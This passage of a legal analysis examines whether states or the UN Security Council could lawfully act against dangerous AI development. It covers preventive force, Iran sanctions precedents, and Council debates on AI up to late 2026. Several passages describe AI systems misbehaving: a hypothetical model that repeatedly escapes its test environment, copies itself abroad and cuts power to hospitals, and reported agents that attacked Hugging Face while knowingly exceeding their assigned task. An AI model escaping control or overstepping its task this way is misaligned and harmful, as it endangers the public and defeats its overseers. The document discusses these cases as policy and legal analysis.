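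The contrast with the unanimous vote of 1981 reflects a change more in politics than in law. The United States claimed no general right to use preventive force. It relied on past Iranian attacks and a continuing conflict. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions to that rule. Even in 2003, the United States made its legal case for invading Iraq by arguing that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, rather than by claiming preventive self-defence.

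Rubinstein's footnote comes closest to a new claim, and it could become important evidence of a change in the law if other governments repeated it and acted on it. So far it concerns nuclear weapons in the hands of regimes that openly threaten others. Preventive force remains unlawful, although a state that now stretches imminence to cover an unpopular nuclear programme can expect less criticism than Israel received in 1981.

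The Iran war also brought attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. SMEX, citing civil society reports, says that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran. These attacks are poor precedents for a peacetime strike on an AI laboratory, because a separate body of law governs what states may target in an armed conflict, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Having once been used to train a military model is not enough. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians.

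### A rival close to a decisive advantage

Suppose two nuclear powers are at peace. One learns that its rival is four months from finishing an AI system that could find all of the first state's nuclear submarines and let the rival destroy them at once. The intelligence is good, but nothing suggests that the rival has decided to use the system. May the first state lawfully bomb the rival's data centre?

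The rival has not committed an armed attack. It would if it attacked the submarines, but so far it has only trained software. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* contends that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening sabotage in response is self-defence. Under the Charter, however, self-defence requires an armed attack, and seeking even an overwhelming military advantage is not one. If the rival later used the system for blackmail, it would be making an unlawful threat of force, but Article 51 does not permit force in response unless an armed attack is at least imminent. The first state also may not threaten a bombing that would be unlawful.

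The danger is plainly not imminent under the *Caroline* test, since the first state has four months to deliberate. It comes closer to being imminent under Schmitt's test. The last chance to act may well come before the system is finished, because afterwards the rival could copy it to hidden computers and use it without warning. The rival does not yet have the capability Schmitt requires, but in Iran's case he was willing to count a weapon that a state would probably acquire soon and could then put beyond reach. The first state fails Schmitt's test because it cannot show that the rival is committed to attacking. Iran's leaders had at least spoken of eliminating Israel, whereas this rival may want the system to deter an attack or to avoid falling behind. Rubinstein's theory of an ongoing conflict would not help the first state, because the two states have not been fighting.

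The best argument for a strike is that self-defence is worth little if a state may use it only after losing the means to defend itself. If a state could lose its nuclear-armed submarines in an afternoon, proof of an attacker's intent might come too late to be useful. But in 1948 the United States could have made much the same argument for attacking the Soviet laboratories working on an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union for attacking Los Alamos. If approaching a decisive capability justified force, two states in a close AI race could each claim a right to bomb the other, and each would have a reason to do it first.

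Necessity is another obstacle, because the first state could use its four months to negotiate, refuse to sell chips, take its evidence to the Security Council or make its submarines harder to find. If sabotage short of force would delay the project, bombing would be harder to justify, though the sabotage might itself be unlawful. The state would not have to prove that the bombing would work. As Cohen and Shany observe, Poland had a right to resist Germany in 1939 even though it had no prospect of winning.

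Proportionality would be easier to satisfy. In the law of self-defence, it limits force to what is needed to avert the attack, so it could allow a strike on the one data centre involved but not on the rival's whole computing industry. Even a limited strike would be unlawful without an actual or imminent armed attack. But if the first state intercepted an order to attack the submarines as soon as the system was ready, the rival would have committed itself to attacking. A strike before the system was complete could then be lawful under Schmitt's test, though probably not yet under the *Caroline* test.

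### A system that its developers cannot control

Now suppose that no one intends an attack, but a model has repeatedly broken out of its test environment. Its developers admit that they cannot control it, and their government lets them continue. If the model escaped and shut down a neighbour's hospitals and power grid, would the neighbour have suffered an armed attack?

Buchan asks whether a state can break the ban on force unintentionally. Most scholars think the state must intend to use force, usually against the particular state it hits. Buchan disagrees, relying partly on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The pilots had an outdated map, but China called the attack a blatant breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". Recent government statements on cyber operations do not require intention either. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects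 that are "intended or reasonably expected".

Buchan would limit responsibility through causation instead. A state would be responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state would have foreseen. If a surveillance drone crashes in a storm, the state that launched it is responsible for the damage if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if it was a freak event. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing can foresee almost anything the system does. Buchan applies this even to software built to copy files that decides on its own to delete them. Buchan thought that AI had not yet reached this stage, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knowingly went beyond their assigned task.

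This is a persuasive account of when an accident violates the ban on force, but it does not show that an accident is an armed attack, which the neighbour needs for self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ doubted that the United States had suffered an armed attack from Iran, partly because nobody had shown that Iran had aimed its mines and a missile specifically at American ships. Some lawyers read this as requiring intention, while others think the Court was only deciding whether the United States was the victim. China protested about its embassy and received compensation, but did not claim a right to strike back.

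Even if the harm need not be intentional, the neighbour has to show that force is needed to stop it. If the home state admits the accident and shuts the model down, bombing its data centre afterwards would be retaliation. If the model is still cutting power to hospitals and the home state refuses to switch it off, the neighbour has a much better claim.

That claim may fail if the laboratory is private, because Buchan's argument covers systems that a state itself deploys, and the actions of a company's escaped model are not normally attributable to the state. Several states, including the United States, say that they may use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. The neighbour could argue that the same reasoning should cover an AI system that runs on servers in such a country and kills people. But other states reject the doctrine even for terrorists,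 and no state has applied it to software that nobody directs.

The neighbour's position is weakest before the model escapes, because it cannot show that an adversary has committed itself to attack. It could argue that the home state has committed itself to running a system that will escape, but Schmitt's test requires an attack to be almost certain, so a one-in-ten chance of disaster would not be enough. *Article XII*, a draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It, invokes Article 51 for pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence, which goes well beyond what states now accept.

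A home state that has lost control of a model has its own reasons to want it stopped, and could invite the neighbour to help. With valid consent, the neighbour could destroy the servers without claiming self-defence. That consent would cover only the home state's territory, so if the model had copied itself to computers in nine other countries, the neighbour would need each country's consent or a separate legal justification for using force there.

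## What can the UN Security Council order states to do?

If an AI model had spread across borders, the Security Council could order every government to switch it off, without needing each country's consent. The same resolution could forbid companies to sell computing power to anyone running the model and, if these measures failed, authorise states to use force.

### From a finding to an order

The Council first makes a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter, such as that there is a threat to the peace. The main legal difference from countermeasures is that no one needs to have broken the law, so the Council could order a project's home state to stop it even if that state had been careful. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, describes these findings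 as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal.

Before deciding on sanctions, the Council may call for provisional measures under Article 40 to keep the situation from getting worse. These do not affect anyone's legal rights or claims, so the Council could call for a 30-day pause in a training run without blaming the home state. The Council must take account of any failure to comply. Although the article's wording is "call upon", the Council can use it to make a demand mandatory, as it did with Iran in 2006.

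Article 41 lists measures short of force, including cutting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", but only as examples. The Council has used the article to freeze bank accounts, ban arms sales and set up criminal courts. Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited the phrase about communications as support for measures against digital networks.

The Council can authorise force under Article 42 without first trying measures short of force. The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements under Article 43 placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever did. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to act, as in November 1990, when it let a coalition use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Article 42 refers to "air, sea, or land forces", and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers cyber operations. Excluding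 them would be strange, because the Council could then authorise states to bomb a data centre but not to wipe its disks remotely.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Whether a passage in a resolution is a decision depends largely on its wording. "Decides that all States shall" normally creates a duty, while "urges" and "encourages" do not. In 1971 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that interpreters must also consider the debates behind a resolution and the Charter articles it invokes. Under Article 48, the Council may choose which members have to act, so it could address an order about advanced chips only to the few countries that make them. A country that lost a large export market as a result would have a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about its economic problems, but no right to compensation.

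Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. Libya tested this rule after the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two suspects, but Libya replied that an aviation treaty let it try them itself. In March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. Two weeks later the ICJ refused to protect Libya's claimed rights while the case continued, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. If the Council ordered states to stop selling chips to a home state, they would not have to honor trade agreements that required them to keep selling.

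### How far a "threat to the peace" can stretch

In 1945 the obvious threat to the peace was an army about to cross a border. The Security Council has since applied the term much more broadly. In January 1992 its members' leaders declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to the peace, and that March the Council applied the term to Libya's failure to renounce terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it extended the term to any act of international terrorism.

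In 2014 the Security Council unanimously determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Cases were then doubling every three weeks, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The Council reasoned that the outbreak could cause civil unrest and undo the progress that Liberia and its neighbours had made in recovering from war. The Global Observatory notes that this was the first time the Council had called a health issue such a threat, and that a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution.

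Resolution 2177 shows how broadly the Council can interpret a threat to the peace, but it is a weak precedent for coercion because the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. The resolution encouraged the affected governments to speed up diagnosis and quarantine, and called on others to lift travel restrictions and send help. The Council was more cautious about COVID-19 in 2020, describing the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace and security.

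An AI system that was spreading out of control and shutting down hospitals in several countries would easily qualify as a threat to the peace. Like Ebola, it would cross borders without anyone intending it, and the affected governments might be unable to stop it alone. A training run is a harder case because no harm has happened yet. The closest precedent is weapons proliferation, which the Council treats as a threat even if nobody has used the weapons. Under the ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment, only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments, but this does not prevent the Council from imposing limits, because every UN member accepted the Council's powers when it joined.

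The Charter also sets no minimum probability of harm and no standard of proof. A one-in-ten chance that a model will escape would probably not support a neighbour's plea of necessity, but the Council could act on it if enough members were persuaded. A home state therefore has little idea what would trigger an order. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 remain underdeveloped.

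### Laws for every state

For most of its history, the Council gave orders about particular crises. But on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted a general law against terrorism, *Resolution 1373 (2001)*. The resolution requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money, deny them safe haven and warn other states of planned attacks. A treaty on terrorist financing already contained some of these duties, but it was not yet in force because too few states had ratified it. The Council made the duties binding on every state in one evening, with no end date.

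The UN Security Council did something similar for weapons in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. States must not help non-state actors, which the resolution defines as people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from obtaining them. Every state must keep account of weapons-related materials, protect them physically, guard its borders and control exports.

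Resolutions 1373 and 1540 each created a committee of all fifteen Council members. States had to report to these committees within 90 days under Resolution 1373 and within six months under Resolution 1540. Experts help the committees check national laws and identify gaps. According to the UN Security Council record, France said when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 that the 1540 committee would take all its decisions unanimously, so any member can block criticism of itself or an ally. Visits to states are by invitation. In 2025, the 1540 committee and its experts visited four states to help with voluntary action plans, according to a United Nations summary of the committee's work. Neither resolution sets a penalty for states that fail to comply, though the Council could impose sanctions separately.

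States have complied much better on paper than in practice. By 2025, 185 states had sent the 1540 committee at least one report and eight had not, according to a United Nations meeting record. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), the small office that serves the Biological Weapons Convention, cited a review which found that states had on record 61% of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and only 50% for biological weapons, eighteen years after the Council had ordered states to act. These figures mostly count laws, and a country can have an export law without customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part. Lack of capacity explains some of the gap, as 24 states had asked the committee for help.

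Governments objected to Resolution 1540 before the Council adopted it. According to *Appendix 11A*, by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the United States had negotiated the text mainly with the other permanent members, which caused "some consternation" elsewhere. An open debate on 22 April 2004 drew more than a third of all UN members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Several states complained there that the Council was taking over the making of treaties, which bind only states that agree to them. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution despite arguing that a body of fifteen was not representative and that the five members with vetoes could never be held to their own promises to disarm.

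Article 41 does not limit the Council to measures that concern a particular situation and end with it, though opponents of such legislation infer that limit from Chapter VII's purpose of dealing with emergencies. States also consented in advance to the Council's decisions under Article 25. Nearly all of them then reported under both resolutions, which makes it hard to argue now that the Council lacked the power to adopt them. The Council has since used this power sparingly, mostly against terrorism. A general law on AI would be lawful in principle, but the complaint that fifteen states are legislating for the rest would return, especially if the permanent members included the main home states.

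### Iran, from a demand to disputed sanctions

Iran is the best example of how the Council increases pressure on one state over a dangerous technology. In February 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had found undeclared nuclear work there, reported Iran to the Council. In July the Council, acting under Article 40, demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment within a month. Iran replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Even if Iran was right, the Council's order took priority under Article 103.

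On 23 December 2006 the Council moved to Article 41 with Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and organisations linked to the programme. Three more rounds of sanctions followed by 2010. In these resolutions the Council never expressly called the programme a threat to the peace. It referred to "proliferation risks", and many lawyers treat the finding of a threat as implied. Meanwhile, Iran went from 164 working centrifuges in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed ones by the time it made a deal.

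Iran reached that deal in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, accepting limits on enrichment and closer inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231 suspended the UN measures and created a procedure, called snapback, for restoring them. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that once a participant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to continue the relief. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback the veto applies to continued relief instead, so Iran's allies cannot block the sanctions' return.

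The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions. On 19 September the Council declined to continue sanctions relief, and a week later it voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). In the view of most of the Council, the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

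China and Russia say that snapback never took effect. They argue that the European states had lost the right to use it by breaking their own commitments under the deal, and that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out the European reading, that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. The resolution's text supports the Europeans, because it let any participant start the process if it believed there was significant non-performance, and the 30 days ended before the expiry date. The Russian and Chinese argument relies instead on a general principle that a party which disregards an agreement cannot claim its benefits. No court has ruled on the dispute. Iran repeated in a letter of 2 December 2026 that the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times'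 *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

The disagreement has stopped the UN from monitoring the sanctions. The sanctions committee has no chair, and China and Russia rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for its panel (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the panel, which had never met. By October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Siasat describes a possible model, the monitoring team that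 a group of states set up after Russia ended the UN's panel on North Korea in 2024.

A resolution on AI could copy snapback, but it would have to automatically restore the sanctions committee, its chair and its experts as well as the sanctions. Otherwise, a permanent member could formally accept the sanctions and then prevent anyone from checking compliance. Speed is another problem. Nine years passed between the Council's first demand to Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal, and a laboratory could train many generations of models in that time.

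### What an AI resolution could contain

The Council could copy much of an AI resolution from texts it has already adopted. The table outlines such a resolution, with a general part for all states and orders that could be addressed to a particular home state.

| Possible clause | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that uncontrolled AI systems and the spread of dangerous AI capabilities threaten the peace | Resolution 1540 on weapons; Resolution 2177 on Ebola | The subject |
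| Makes every state outlaw the development of such capabilities without a licence | Resolution 1540's ban on private weapons programmes | It would cover ordinary companies |
| Makes every state keep track of advanced chips and secure model weights | Resolution 1540's rules on weapons materials | Weights are easy to copy and hard to count |
| Requires export controls and checks on end users | Resolution 1540 | Control of remote access as well as shipments |
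| Requires a state to warn others when a system escapes | Resolution 1373's duty to give early warning of terrorism | It would cover accidents |
| Requires reports to a committee within 90 days | Resolution 1373 | Nothing |
| Orders a named home state to suspend a training run | The 2006 demand that Iran suspend enrichment | No inspectors would have reported first |
| Sends inspectors into laboratories | Resolution 687 (1991), on Iraq's weapons | Iraq had just lost a war |
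| Orders networks to block an escaped system's traffic | None; Article 41 mentions communications | The use of this power on the internet |
| Forbids all states to train models above a fixed amount of computing power | None | A general limit on what governments may build |

Defining a dangerous AI capability would be the Council's hardest task. Resolution 1540 could rely on treaties and existing control lists for its definitions. Resolution 1373 left terrorism undefined, and some governments used the resolution to justify broad laws against their opponents. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it would catch harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. A threshold based on capability tests would be more accurate, but somebody would have to run the tests, and states would have to trust the results.

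Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI models. It requires states to control technology that could be used to design biological weapons if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers that technology or a national control list includes it. If a government listed a model that could help design a pathogen, it could argue that the resolution also obliged it to secure the model's weights. But the resolution largely lets governments choose what to list, so it would not force a reluctant home state to list anything.

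A general limit on AI training would have the weakest legal basis. Resolution 1540 restricts private groups and expressly leaves states' rights under the main weapons treaties unchanged. Article 26 of the Charter requires the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the members, which suggests that the members would have to agree before a general arms limit became binding. The Council could argue that AI models are not armaments, or that Article 41 gives it a separate power in emergencies. An order to pause training temporarily in response to a particular danger would have a stronger legal basis.

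The NYU Center doubts that the permanent members would agree on even a new Council body for AI, so it recommends adapting existing tools. The Council could hold regular briefings on AI, include AI risks in its work on particular countries, and have its expert panels look for violations that technology makes possible. It could also clarify when AI amounts to a threat under Article 39. According to the Center, the Council mostly has the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them.

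Clarifying Article 39 would help most with dangerous AI, since governments would know in advance what evidence might lead to an order. Regular briefings would also give the Council some of the technical knowledge it lacks. The Center thinks members could more easily agree to use AI for conflict prevention and peacekeeping, but that would not stop a hazardous training run. Its study is mainly about AI in conflicts, so its proposals are better suited to a militia that uses AI to choose targets than to a company whose model escapes during a test. Expert panels are also vulnerable to opposition from Council members, as Russia and China showed over Iran.

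### What the Council may not do

Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, which include peace, human rights and the equality of states. These are broad enough to allow almost any honest attempt to remove a danger. They might rule out an order that members adopted merely to help their own AI companies against a competitor, but that motive would be hard to prove.

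Most lawyers also accept that the Council is bound by peremptory norms, rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide, torture and slavery, so it could not order a government to torture an engineer for a password. In 1993 Judge Elihu Lauterpacht of the ICJ considered whether the Council's arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia conflicted with the ban on genocide. The embargo had left Bosnia's Muslims poorly armed against forces that were killing them. Lauterpacht suggested that it might have made UN members unwilling accomplices to genocide, and that Article 103 could not give it priority over a peremptory norm. The Court did not rule on the point, and the embargo continued.

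No court has a general power to strike down the Council's resolutions, although judges sometimes have to examine one to decide a case. Duško Tadić, the first person tried by the tribunal that the Council created in 1993 for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to set up a criminal court. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges held that they could examine the question, and that the Council's discretion under Article 39 is wide but not unlimited. They ruled against Tadić because the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. By the same reasoning, the Council could create an international AI inspectorate, although the Charter doesn't mention one.

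Sanctions on individuals have met more resistance. In October 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, holding that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. The court did not review the UN resolution. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests to be taken off the list, and Kadi came off it in 2012.

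If the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of an AI company's directors, European courts would expect evidence of what each director had done. The best evidence might be secret intelligence, or test results that would reveal how to build the dangerous system. If a court annulled the freeze for lack of evidence, Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter would still require EU governments to carry out the Security Council's order, but EU law would forbid them to.

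## Has the Security Council been willing to act on AI?

The Security Council could order a home state to stop a dangerous training run, but only if its members voted to do so. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. By early December 2026 it had discussed the subject many times but had not ordered any state to act on it.

### Five meetings

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer 2023) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the world could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. According to the United Nations, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and urged the Council to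 "exercise leadership on AI". The United States called the second meeting, in December 2024, and neither meeting produced an agreed text.

South Korea chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025, an open debate in which states outside the Council could also speak. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported beforehand that most members saw misuse of AI as a potential threat to the peace but disagreed about what the Council should do. The debate ended without a common text. On 31 December four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued their own statement, committing to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the statement contains no position on how to govern AI.

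France held the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described how his company had used AI to fight off the attack. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers real and close, and said the Council could not stop them alone. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace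 of development.

For the fifth meeting, on 24 November 2026, Latvia chose the broader subject of resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Its ambassador had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

The only new body that autumn was an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, due to meet for the first time in November. Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة* reports that Greece and Latvia set it up with eight other Council members. Setting up the group required no vote, although ten members are enough to pass a resolution if no permanent member vetoes it. Groups of this kind prepare members for negotiations but don't make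 decisions.

The Council has never adopted a resolution on AI, or even a presidential statement, which normally creates no legal duties but needs all fifteen members to agree to its wording. By March 2026 they had agreed on only one such statement about technology, a Swiss text of October 2024 on scientific developments in general. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the secretary-general to cover scientific advances in reports on particular crises, and mentioned expert advice. Negotiators removed both, along with a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science. In September 2026, after reportedly tense talks, members were due to adopt a statement with new wording on technology, but its subject was terrorism, according to UN News.

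Council members have been cautious about particular incidents too. After a large cyberattack on Georgia's government, courts and media in 2019, they discussed it once, in private, with no formal outcome. Britain, Estonia and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. States that write to the Council about cyberattacks rarely ask it to determine that a threat to the peace exists.

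The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks the debates matter even without resolutions, because states that keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" help turn them into customary law. This is plausible for autonomous weapons, where many governments use the phrase. It is much less plausible for limits on training AI models, which the United States has opposed in the same debates.

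### What the permanent members want

The **United States** has changed its position most. In 2024 it put AI on the Council's agenda, but in September 2025, under President Trump, it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Stimson Center noted. A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to halt development or restrict it through new global structures. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice.

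**China** compared AI to a "runaway horse" in 2023. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). But China's support for cooperation does not necessarily mean it would support Council orders. When members discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in 2024, China called the subject highly technical and preferred to discuss it elsewhere.

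**Russia** doubts that AI as a general subject belongs on the Council's agenda, and says that debates there duplicate work in bodies open to every state. It has also argued that Council meetings about cyberattacks may turn into exchanges of unproven accusations as long as nobody can reliably trace the attacks. That objection has some force for AI, since few governments can examine a foreign laboratory's models.

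**Britain** made the fullest case for action. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that the industry's own founders were warning of disaster, and that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He asked for rigorous tests of frontier models, government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse, but he did not ask the Council to order any of this. Britain plans to pursue a single set of global standards and to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

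**France** also called for an international framework, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September 2026 meeting. France supports Council debates on AI but wants them to complement other efforts, including the AI summits it has helped host.

So the two permanent members keenest on rules look mainly to other forums, and the United States opposes global rules in any forum.

### Elected members and everyone else

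Greece has asked the most of the Council. In 2025 its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that the Council must "rise to govern the age of AI" as it once rose to the challenge of nuclear weapons, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Slovenia wanted regular briefings. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, said in November 2026 that developers should test models before release and that states should share information about incidents, as Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026) reports. Morocco, which was not a Council member, came closest to suggesting enforcement when it proposed that the Council consider a measure like Resolution 1540, its 2004 law on weapons of mass destruction, for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

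Other states worry more about exclusion from AI than about escaped models. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations. Brazil accepted that the Council should respond to incidents but cautioned against treating AI mainly as a security problem.

India's position shows how hard it would be to write a resolution that satisfies all these governments. In November 2026 its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called misuse of AI by terrorists a matter of grave concern. He also objected to countries using export controls and licences to deny others technology and stay ahead, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). A resolution modelled on 1540 would rely on export controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

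### How the veto works

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on matters of substance need nine votes and no veto. A resolution can still pass if a permanent member abstains. Decisions on procedure, such as whether to discuss a subject, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. Russia can therefore object to debates on AI but cannot stop them if nine members want them.

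Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, mainly under Chapter VI of the Charter. If Australia brought its complaint about OpenAI's agents to the Council as a dispute with the United States, the United States would have to abstain from a vote to recommend a settlement. But it could veto an order under Chapter VII to suspend the company's tests. Even under Chapter VI, members have rarely insisted on abstention, and a state can try to avoid it by arguing that the matter is a "situation" and not a dispute.

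Russia used this power to protect itself in February 2022, when it vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine that eleven members had supported. The United States and China, which host most of the leading AI laboratories, could each veto a resolution against an AI project on their own territory or in a friendly country.

### The climate draft of 2021

The Security Council has not yet voted on a draft resolution about AI. The closest test of its members' attitude to a new kind of threat came on 13 December 2021, when they voted on a draft from Ireland and Niger about climate change and security. The draft would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict and asked the secretary-general for a report. It included no sanctions or limits on emissions. More than 110 states co-sponsored it and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia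 vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

Russia argued that the climate draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India said that climate policy belonged in the UN climate convention. Russia now makes similar objections to Council action on AI. A general resolution on AI would probably get less support than the climate draft, because the United States voted for that draft but opposes global AI governance. A resolution that limited AI training would also demand far more of states than a request for a report.

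The climate vote is weaker evidence of how the Council would respond to an AI emergency. Warming does its damage over decades, and members could disagree about whether it had caused any particular war. They could hardly deny that there was a crisis if an AI system were shutting down hospitals in several countries.

### Ways round a veto

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted a resolution called "Uniting for Peace". Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session, and no state has a veto in the Assembly.

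The closest precedent for a ban on chip sales dates from May 1951, when the General Assembly recommended that states stop shipping arms, oil and strategic materials to China after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War. The Soviet Union and its allies ignored the recommendation, as they were legally free to do. A similar recommendation on chips would lend political support to governments that wanted to stop selling them, but it would probably not release those governments from trade treaties as a Council order would. The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution also provides for the Assembly to recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run that had not yet harmed anyone would be at most a threat to the peace.

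Recommendations on peace and security also need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The non-binding text excluded military uses, called for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed monopolies, which CNews says Western states resisted. The resolution won 58% of the votes cast, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. An embargo on a leading AI power would be much more divisive.

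Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The permanent member that cast the veto may explain its vote, but the Assembly cannot overturn it. The debate makes a veto more embarrassing, particularly for a government that wants support from developing countries. It would not restrain a government that believed its security depended on keeping its lead in AI.

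Article 99 of the Charter lets the secretary-general bring to the Council any matter he believes may threaten international peace. He could use it to report an escaped model even if no government wanted to accuse the model's home state. But he has no vote in the Council. Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

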